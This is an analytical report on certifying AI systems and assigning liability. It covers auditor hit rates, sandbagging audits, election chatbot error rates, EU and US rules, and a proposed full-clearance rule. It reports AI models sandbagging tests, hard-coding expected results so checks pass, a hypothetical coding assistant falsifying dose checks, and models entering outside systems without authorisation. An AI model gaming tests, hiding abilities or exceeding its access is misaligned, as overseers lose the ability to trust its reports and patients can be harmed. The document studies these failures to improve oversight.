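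Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rates suggest. If each audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of five audits would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But the auditor found some behaviours almost always and others almost never. With chat alone, it identified a model that withheld information out of concern for animals in 60 of 64 audits. In one group of models, it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits.

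Which behaviours the auditor found depended on the tool it used. When it could read summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But in 41 of 64 audits, instead of 17, it recognised a tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

Auditors can also fail to use the evidence they have. One planted behaviour resembled that of the coding assistant. When given impossible programming problems, the model wrote in the expected test results and presented this as a complete solution. A tool that reads internal activity picked up patterns about the format of programming problems, but the auditor still asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check for faked results.

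A real audit could have higher or lower hit rates than these. The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which leaves traces that may make them easier to find. The auditor was also told that there was something to find and had ten guesses, which made a hit more likely. But the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by the standards of late 2026 and had a tight budget, so a stronger one with more time would probably do better.

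Real auditors must also avoid accusing harmless systems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute could tell sandbagging models from harmless ones. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, so that a dangerous model seems harmless. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had 160 working hours to work out which ones did. The second team missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones, so it classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

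That is worse than tossing a coin, although Taylor and colleagues caution that so few models and a single team of auditors cannot support a statistical estimate. The other team had also given the harmless models odd behaviours to mislead the auditors, so an accidental fault might be easier to spot. Permission to train the models did help, because training on a single correct worked example brought out the full abilities of every sandbagging model. But it also improved some of the harmless ones, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

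A certifier can use the auditors' hit rate to judge how much to trust an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the certifier thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a hidden harmful behaviour, and the auditors never raise false alarms. If the auditors find 58% of such behaviours, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 30%. If they find 22%, the chance falls only to about 44%. If they found 99.6%, it would fall to 0.4%.

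If an auditor found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours, this would show with 95% confidence only that it finds at least 81% of behaviours like them. To show a hit rate of 99.6% with the same confidence, researchers would have to plant about 750 different behaviours and the auditor would have to find every one.

### What published failure rates count

Developers and outside testers publish many failure rates, and those for the same product can differ enormously because they measure different things. Elections are a good example, since several organisations tested chatbots before the US midterms of November 2026.

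In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.7 had responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in a test about elections. By the 3 ÷ n formula, this shows a failure rate below 0.5% for prompts like those. In longer simulated conversations, where an attacker gradually tried to steer the model towards helping with an influence operation, it responded appropriately 94% of the time, a failure rate of about 6%.

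In October, an outside test found that one in three Claude answers about voting rules were wrong or outdated. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published this figure for a US nonprofit in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The figure does not contradict Anthropic's result, because a model can refuse to write propaganda and still give the wrong registration deadline.

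Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives a third kind of figure, which measures how often users ask for something forbidden but not how often the model complies. The company sampled 250,000 conversations from one week and estimated that requests breaking its election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations. That is at most about five conversations in the sample, so the estimate could have been half or twice as large by chance.

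| Figure | Event | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Inappropriate response by Claude Opus 4.7 | 600 test prompts about elections |
| About 6% | Inappropriate response by the same model | Longer simulated influence operations |
| About 33% | Wrong or outdated answer by Claude | Test questions about voting rules |
| 0.002% | User request that broke the election rules | US conversations with Claude in one week |

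The same errors can look rare when they are divided by a larger total. Anthropic found that about 0.51% of US conversations were specifically about elections or voting. If all of these were questions about voting rules and Claude got a third wrong, only 0.17% of all conversations would contain such an error. That figure would help someone estimate how many complaints to expect, but a voter asking about a deadline needs the one-third error rate, and neither rate measures how many people missed a deadline.

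### The same chatbots in different configurations

The October test covered seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers asked them questions, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions, about candidates and voting in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers. In a sample of answers about voting procedures, 13.9% were wrong or outdated and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

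That average describes few of the products well. A quarter of Copilot's voting answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a tenth of ChatGPT's. Results also varied by language. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English, a gap that a certifier testing only in English would have missed.

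Anthropic questioned whether the researchers had tested the product that voters use. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, part of the test used Claude's API, the interface through which other companies build the model into their software. An Anthropic spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked answers from the API against those from the website and found them comparable.

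The nonprofit's comparison is a reasonable answer, though it was an internal check. Even if the safeguards explained the whole difference, the result would still matter to any company that builds a voting guide on the API and to the people who use the guide, although it would apply to a different configuration from the one on Anthropic's website.

The number of prompts in a conversation can also reverse a test's result. NPR tested five chatbots for *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Its testers posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked whom to vote for. All five chatbots declined at first, so a test that stopped at the first answer would have recorded no failures. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal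 and the conservative a list of candidates. None did so for the independent.

Changing the configuration does not always change the result. States United's *AI and Elections* tested chatbots through a ChatGPT subscription, a private Google session, and a Google account with a history of visits to sites that cast doubt on election results. Under every condition, the chatbots were inconsistent in directing voters to their state's official election website. A fault that persists across such changes is more likely to come from the product than from the test setup.

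Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a September study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. In October, researchers found a failure rate of 13.9%, but they counted only answers that were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Because this definition is narrower, the lower rate does not show that the chatbots improved.

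The correct answers change as well. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer that passed testing in one election year can therefore be wrong in the next, even if the model has not changed.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic updated the default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. The October error rates may therefore no longer apply to either product, and someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the changes helped.

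## How much residual risk do the rules for AI accept, and what would a full-clearance rule say?

Testing can establish an upper bound on how often an AI system fails, but somebody has to decide how low that bound must be. The main rules for AI set no maximum probability of harm. Under these rules, developers are to make risks "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized", and in most cases the developer decides when it has done so. None of the rules allows a fixed share of harmful behaviours to remain, the way the 99.6% standard did with mines.

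### The EU's AI Act

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people. Under *Article 9*, the provider, usually the developer, must manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The clause does not specify who judges this. In practice the provider usually does, because the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, although national regulators can challenge the result. In demining, by contrast, a government decides what risk is tolerable.

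Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". This sounds stricter than all reasonable effort, since a measure can be feasible and still cost too much, but another paragraph limits the whole article to risks that somebody can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce. The final text also applies the acceptability test only to "relevant" residual risk, whereas the Commission's original draft applied it to "any" residual risk.

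Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but it does not prescribe the thresholds. One provider could choose a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000 and another a rate of 1 in 100, if each could defend its choice. Setting the threshold beforehand is still useful because it stops providers from changing it after they see the results.

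These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, and to systems built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA. Regulators and standards bodies could use the delay to explain what "acceptable" means. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* says further guidance is necessary for the Act's safeguards to keep up with the technology.

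### The EU's code of practice

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers of the most advanced ones can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer should decide whether a model's "systemic", or large-scale, risks are acceptable. Every signatory must assess four of these risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The developer writes its own acceptance criteria, explains why meeting them would make the risk acceptable, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. It must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests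 and safeguards that may fail, much as deminers keep searching for some distance beyond the outermost mine.

The criteria normally take the form of risk tiers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that developers must set these tiers in advance and define them by measurable capabilities. A tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Testers can measure this ability more easily than the chance that somebody will use it to cause an outbreak, but the ability alone does not determine the risk. The code covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but this prominent threshold only determines which models need an assessment and does not limit how much risk they are allowed to pose.

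### State laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses numbers, but for the size of a harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain routes to such harm count, including help with weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control. The law does not specify how probable the harm may be. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their own thresholds, and then follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California and the EU, and its term "systemic" risks includes California's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks.

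New York's legislature went further in June 2025 with a bill called the RAISE Act. It would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so a court could have decided how much risk was too much. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's approach.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises four layers of control:

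- internal controls on its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass this test if they worked as the company intended. Much therefore depends on the minimum standards for the controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that these are internal standards, so each company writes its own. The companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but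 the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring them, but the question is fair, given how many planted behaviours auditors miss in trials.

One promise in the accord does resemble full clearance. The companies promise to prevent their models from breaking into computer systems or using them "in unintended ways", and they make no allowance for even a few intrusions. But the accord does not specify which uses count as unintended or how thoroughly anyone must look for violations, and developers have not achieved such complete prevention. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation from test environments, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

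### Developers' own frameworks

OpenAI has the most fully documented internal rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts models by dangerous capability. The company does not release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

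OpenAI describes these thresholds in words. In September 2026 it concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with suitable tools the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Crossing the threshold triggered stronger safeguards, but the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain with them in place. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

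Later in September the company published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Nuclear power and aviation already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be difficult.

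*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. After the training team has written its case, a colleague who did not help write it looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.

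The process is demanding, and demining has no close counterpart to the dissenting report. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the guidelines cover training runs, while a certificate would cover a finished system in use.

| Rule | Test | Type of rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | Judgement, plus test thresholds fixed in advance | Usually the provider |
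| EU code of practice | Systemic risks meet criteria fixed in advance | Process and judgement | The developer |
| California's law | Developer publishes and follows a framework | Process | The developer |
| White House accord | Controls are "operating as intended" | Process | The company, with an outside auditor |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Judgement | OpenAI's leadership |
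| OpenAI's safety cases | Argument survives dissent and review | Process and judgement | Senior staff, each with a veto |

### Would a numerical limit be better?

Some researchers want regulators or developers to state how much risk is too much. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed risk thresholds for this purpose in 2024. One such threshold might be that a model must not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to around one in 100 million per year. Keeley's one-in-a-million rule for people living near old munitions also sets a numerical limit on risk.

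The main argument for a numerical limit is that it would apply equally to every developer, whereas words such as "acceptable" allow two developers to reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Developers would also have to explain how they arrived at a claimed risk of, say, one in a million. The public could see how much risk it was being asked to accept and compare it with the limits for power stations or aircraft.

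The usual objection is that nobody can measure such risks. A developer can test whether a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline, because this happens often and someone can look up the answer, but can't run a model through millions of test years and count the catastrophes. An estimate of one in 100 million would depend on assumptions about attackers, safeguards and the model's behaviour, and small changes in several of these could move the result a thousandfold. Koessler and colleagues accept this and recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to decide about a particular model. The EU code, of which Anderljung was a vice-chair, takes a similar approach.

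It also matters what a limit applies to, because small risks from individual models add up. Suppose each new model may carry a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If six companies each release four models a year, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.24%, or one in 420. Over ten years it is about 2.4%. Few people would accept that total, even though every developer would have met the limit. Keeley's limit for Laos had the same problem.

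A numerical standard is therefore most useful where failures are common enough to count. For rare catastrophes, it may help developers think clearly, but a certifier could not check whether a system met it. The 99.6% standard had the same problem. Demining standards kept numbers for inspection after dropping them from the definition of cleared land, and an AI rule could do the same.

### A draft rule

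Full clearance sets the limits of the search and allows no missed mines within them. A rule for AI that did the same might read as follows.

1. The certificate names the version of the system, the tools and data it can reach, the tasks and languages it covers, and the people who may use it.
2. The authority lists the kinds of harmful behaviour that testers must look for, and defines each by what the system does, whatever the cause.
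3. For each kind, the authority sets a minimum testing effort, including the methods, the number of tests, the working hours and the testers' access to the system.
4. No harmful behaviour of a listed kind is known to remain within the scope. A behaviour counts as known if the required testing would very probably have revealed it.
5. The developer makes all reasonable effort to find and correct such behaviours, and records what it tested, what it found, how it corrected each fault and why it stopped.
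6. The certificate states in plain language what nobody tested, and discloses any known faults of unlisted kinds.
7. Inspectors may use numerical limits to decide whether the testing was good enough. No number entitles a developer to leave a known fault of a listed kind in place.
8. If anybody later finds a listed behaviour within the scope, the authority suspends the certificate until the developer has corrected it.

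The draft rule's scope corresponds to the specified area in mine clearance, its testing effort to the specified depth, and its list to the specified types of ordnance. The fourth clause is weaker than the full-clearance requirement it is based on, because an undetected harmful behaviour breaches the draft rule only if the required tests should have caught it. A mine left within the agreed limits breaches the full-clearance requirement even if nobody has found it.

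The difference exists because nobody has evidence about AI systems comparable to the evidence on mine clearance. Inspectors in five countries found about one missed item per 1.9 million square metres, so most cleared fields probably do contain no mines within the limits. Every AI system might fail a rule that demanded the absence of all harmful behaviour, known or unknown, and certifiers would soon stop taking such a rule seriously. Under the eighth clause, a fault counts as soon as somebody finds it, which restores some of the lost strictness.

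### Applying the rule to the coding assistant

Suppose the developer of the hospital coding assistant applies for a certificate. The certificate would cover one fixed version that repairs dose-calculating programs in two programming languages for hospital software staff who write their requests in English. The assistant can edit a program's files but cannot reach live patient records. The authority lists four kinds of harmful behaviour: falsifying a check, reporting work it has not done, entering systems outside the job, and disclosing patient data.

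To look for falsified checks, testers must run 3,000 jobs drawn at random from hospitals' past work and another 600 that they know to be impossible. As before, the assistant cannot do one job in a hundred, and it tampers with the check on one in twenty of those. Testers would find an average of 1.5 falsified checks among the random jobs, with a 22% chance of finding none. They would find about 30 among the impossible jobs, so the assistant fails the test.

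The assistant could pass a 99.6% rule. If the rule required 99.6% of jobs to be free of harmful behaviour, the assistant would pass because it behaves properly in 99.95% of them. At a deployer that runs 10,000 jobs a day, it would falsify five checks a day, and the rule would allow up to 40. If the rule instead required the developer to remove 99.6% of the harmful behaviours it had found, the result would depend on how many it had found. A developer that had corrected every behaviour except the tampering would pass if it had found 300 (99.7% removed) but fail if it had found 20 (95% removed).

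Under the draft rule, the developer has to correct the behaviour before applying again. It retrains the assistant, but since retraining may only hide a fault, it also removes the assistant's permission to edit the files that contain the checks. The assistant could still cheat by writing a program that returns right answers for the checked doses and wrong ones for all others, so testers give it 600 new impossible repairs and look for both kinds of cheating. This time they find none, and the assistant passes.

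By the 3 ÷ n formula, 600 clean tests show that the assistant cheats in fewer than 0.5% of impossible repairs, and in fewer than one in 20,000 jobs overall. A deployer with 10,000 jobs a day could still see a falsified check every two days without contradicting the test results. To lower that limit to one a year, testers would need about 110,000 clean results on impossible repairs. An authority deciding how much testing to require must therefore consider how many people will use the system, just as an authority setting a clearance depth considers who will dig there.

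| What the tests find | 99.6% of known behaviours removed | 99.6% of jobs harmless | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering remains, 299 other behaviours corrected | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Tampering remains, 19 other behaviours corrected | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Tampering corrected, no other known faults | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Misleading comments in one job in 100, 299 other behaviours corrected | Pass | Fail | Pass, with the fault disclosed |

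In the last row, the assistant adds comments to its code that could mislead the next programmer. The draft rule allows this because it isn't on the authority's list, but a limit on harmful jobs would catch it. Any list has this weakness, since it covers only the behaviours someone has put on it. Disclosure reduces the danger because the hospital can take precautions and the authority can add the behaviour to its list for later certificates.

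### When the developer narrows the scope

A developer can pass more easily by narrowing what the certificate covers. In the crudest case, it would cover "only repairs within the assistant's ability". This would exclude every job in which the assistant cheats, but the certificate would be worthless because neither the hospital nor the assistant knows beforehand which repairs are impossible. A certificate must define its scope by something a user can check before starting a job, such as the programming language or file type.

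A certificate's scope can be clear but unrealistic. If half a hospital's staff write their requests in Spanish, a certificate that covers only English protects them only if somebody stops the assistant from answering in Spanish. The rule should therefore require the developer to block uses outside the scope where possible, and to set the scope from records of how people use such systems. Article 9 already requires providers to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The authority should refuse a scope that leaves out most foreseeable use, as a demining authority would refuse to certify a path that bypassed the village's well.

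A narrow scope can be legitimate. A developer that tests its assistant thoroughly in two languages and says so is more helpful than one that tests it superficially in twenty, because the hospital knows what the assistant has been tested for. The developer can apply to extend the certificate later.

### When the developer looks less hard

A rule that forbids known faults gives developers a reason not to look for them. A developer that runs few tests will find few faults, and may be certified sooner than a competitor that tested properly. Full clearance in demining has less of this problem because deminers who search carelessly endanger themselves, while an AI developer's staff run no such risk.

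The main defences are the minimum testing effort and the provision that treats a fault as known if the required tests would very probably have revealed it. Without that provision, a developer could skip the 600 impossible repairs and plead ignorance. The developer should also have to keep the results of every test it runs, including those it abandons, so that it cannot stop a series when the results look bad and start another.

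Testers can meet a required number of tests with bad ones, so inspectors also need to measure the testers by planting harmful behaviours for them to find. Suppose the authority wants 90% confidence that testers find at least 80% of such behaviours. If it plants 11, the testers would have to find them all. A team that finds 90% on average would manage this less than a third of the time, so the authority might instead plant 32 and allow three misses, a standard that team would meet about 60% of the time. This numerical tolerance is of the permitted kind because it applies to measuring the search and does not excuse any fault.

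Current auditors would probably fail to meet the standard. In AuditBench, the automated auditor found only 58% of planted behaviours with its best tool. An authority would have to start by requiring a lower hit rate, state that rate on the certificate, and raise it as methods improved.

An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to find many faults. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is more access than a demining inspector usually needs, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite. Under the draft rule, the authority should appoint the inspectors, or at least choose them from a list the developer does not control.

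The record of all reasonable effort also needs a critical reader. OpenAI's dissenting report would be a good addition, provided that its author did not answer to the team seeking the certificate. The authority will also have to decide how much effort is reasonable. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. A fair rule would base the required effort on the harm a system could do, regardless of the company's size.

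### When the developer cannot remove a fault

A deminer who finds a mine can blow it up, but a developer who finds a harmful behaviour may retrain the model several times and still see it in one test in 5,000. Deliberate misuse is the most awkward case, because by December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tried. If the authority listed "giving harmful instructions to a determined attacker" without limiting the attacker's effort, perhaps no general-purpose chatbot would qualify.

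Part of the answer is to judge the whole system, so the developer does not have to remove a tendency from the model if something else reliably prevents the harm, such as a withdrawn permission, a filter or a person who must approve each change. The testers must then try to defeat that safeguard too. For attacks by users, the testing effort can serve as the depth limit. If a certificate states that skilled testers spent 200 hours on a system without getting past its safeguards, an attack that needs 300 hours would lie below the specified depth.

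The difficulty of finding a fault protects people less in an AI system than a mine's depth does in a field. A mine at 25 centimetres stays there until someone digs, and each farmer would have to dig separately. But once one attacker has spent 300 hours finding an attack and published the method, everybody else can copy it in a minute. The rule must therefore treat a published attack as a known fault within the scope, however long it took to find, and suspend the certificate until the developer has dealt with it.

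Some faults will survive all this in systems that are still worth using. An assistant that falsifies one check in a million jobs might replace programmers who make dangerous mistakes far more often. The authority could let hospitals use it, but should not call it clear. GICHD's distinction between "released land" and "cleared land" is a precedent. A second type of permit could name the fault, limit the number of uses, require a person to review the checks, and expire after a fixed period. The developer would have to show how it had tried to fix the fault and which existing harm the system reduces. The authority, not the developer, would then decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking, and hospitals would know about the risk.

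## Who is liable when a certified AI system causes harm?

Suppose the hospital coding assistant passes its test of 600 impossible repairs without cheating, receives a certificate and goes into service. A year later it encounters a fault it cannot repair, and writes a program that returns correct results only for the doses the hospital checks. A nurse relies on a wrong result, and a patient suffers injuries that cost €500,000.

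That cost could fall on the developer that trained the assistant, the hospital that deployed it, the certifier that tested it, or the state that authorised the certificate. If the law makes none of them pay, the patient bears it.

### Fault and strict liability

Under fault liability, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. An injured patient's lawyer would have to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, and show that it would have prevented the injury. The developer would reply that it ran every test the certificate required. If the court accepts that as reasonable care, the patient gets nothing from the developer.

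Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. The patient usually still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but a clean test record does not excuse the developer if the program gives the wrong dose.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that both rules can lead a company to take the same precautions. Suppose another round of tests costs €100,000 and has a 30% chance of preventing the €500,000 injury. The tests would prevent €150,000 of harm on average, so a well-informed court would find the developer careless for skipping them. A strictly liable developer would run them too, because they cost less than the damages they avoid. If the tests cost €200,000, the developer would skip them under either rule. If the injury then happened, the patient would bear the loss under fault liability,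 and the developer would bear it under strict liability.

Courts seldom have such figures for AI systems. If only the developer's staff know that a useful test exists, patients can't accuse the company of omitting it. Under fault liability, the developer can then skip the test without being held liable, but strict liability would still give it a reason to run the test. This favours strict liability for AI, whose developers know far more about testing than judges do.

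### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has chosen strict liability for software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free, open-source software not supplied commercially. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, although a substantial update can turn an old system into a new product.

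Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria was late, and its government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

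Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would take the assistant's certificate into account, but the certificate would not be a defence. A list of untested uses would not be a defence either, because the directive does not let manufacturers escape liability by "listing all conceivable side effects". A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Every copy of an AI model is identical, so one successful claim could make later claims much easier.

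The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, however, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. The court then presumes that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use.

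Another presumption helps with opaque systems. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works internally. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

### The defence for undiscoverable defects

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer knew.

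Suppose the assistant cheats in one of every 1,000 impossible repairs. The 600 tests behind its certificate would have a 55% chance of missing this (0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). With 5,000 tests of the same kind, the chance would be under 1%. The developer could have found the cheating by running more tests of a known kind, so the defence should fail even though the developer did everything the authority asked. A demining operator who also did everything the authority asked, but whose approved detector could not pick up a certain mine, would normally have made all reasonable effort and owe nothing.

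The defence is more plausible for a model that recognises tests in a way no published method can detect. Even then, a court might decide that the general danger was well known. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the defence in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. The bottler argued that no inspection could have found the hairline crack, but the court held that the industry knew bottles could crack, and it confined the defence to design faults. A flaw in an AI model is in every copy, which makes it look more like a design fault, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

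If a developer can still update its system, the relevant knowledge also includes what becomes known while the system remains under its control. A test published in 2028 could therefore defeat the defence for a system released in 2027. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify this in the public interest. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence for any product.

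### What the directive leaves out

If a software company builds another developer's model into a hospital product and a fault in the model harms a patient, the patient can claim full compensation from either the company or the developer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand also counts as the manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the product does not, unless it substantially modifies the product and puts it back into service. The patient could still sue the hospital for negligence under national law.

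The directive compensates people for only some kinds of harm.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Yes |
| The assistant deletes somebody's private photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money or they are lost for good |
| The hospital pays programmers to redo the work | No, because only people can claim, and not for purely financial loss |
| A patient's records leak | No, data protection law applies instead |
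| An AI agent makes a bad purchase | No, this is purely financial loss |
| A model breaks into a company's servers during its developer's own tests | Almost certainly not |

Customers can therefore have to bear financial losses caused by an agent, and ActuIA reports that the bank JPMorgan makes its clients bear the losses its agent causes. The last row matters because several developers have reported such break-ins. A company cannot claim under the directive, and a developer can argue in its defence that it never put the system on the market.

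The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, could have filled some of these gaps. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates what developers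 must do and does not compensate the people they harm, so her reply does not address the complaint. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

A new law would also have to divide responsibility between the companies that build a model, adapt it and use it. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discusses this problem in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

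### Chatbot cases in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot first had to persuade a court that it is a product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the app's output was protected speech, and kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged supplier of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

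The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide in San Francisco in August 2025, claiming defective design and negligence. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

Many more suits have followed. A Canadian mother sued in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the litigation as mounting. On 16 October, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

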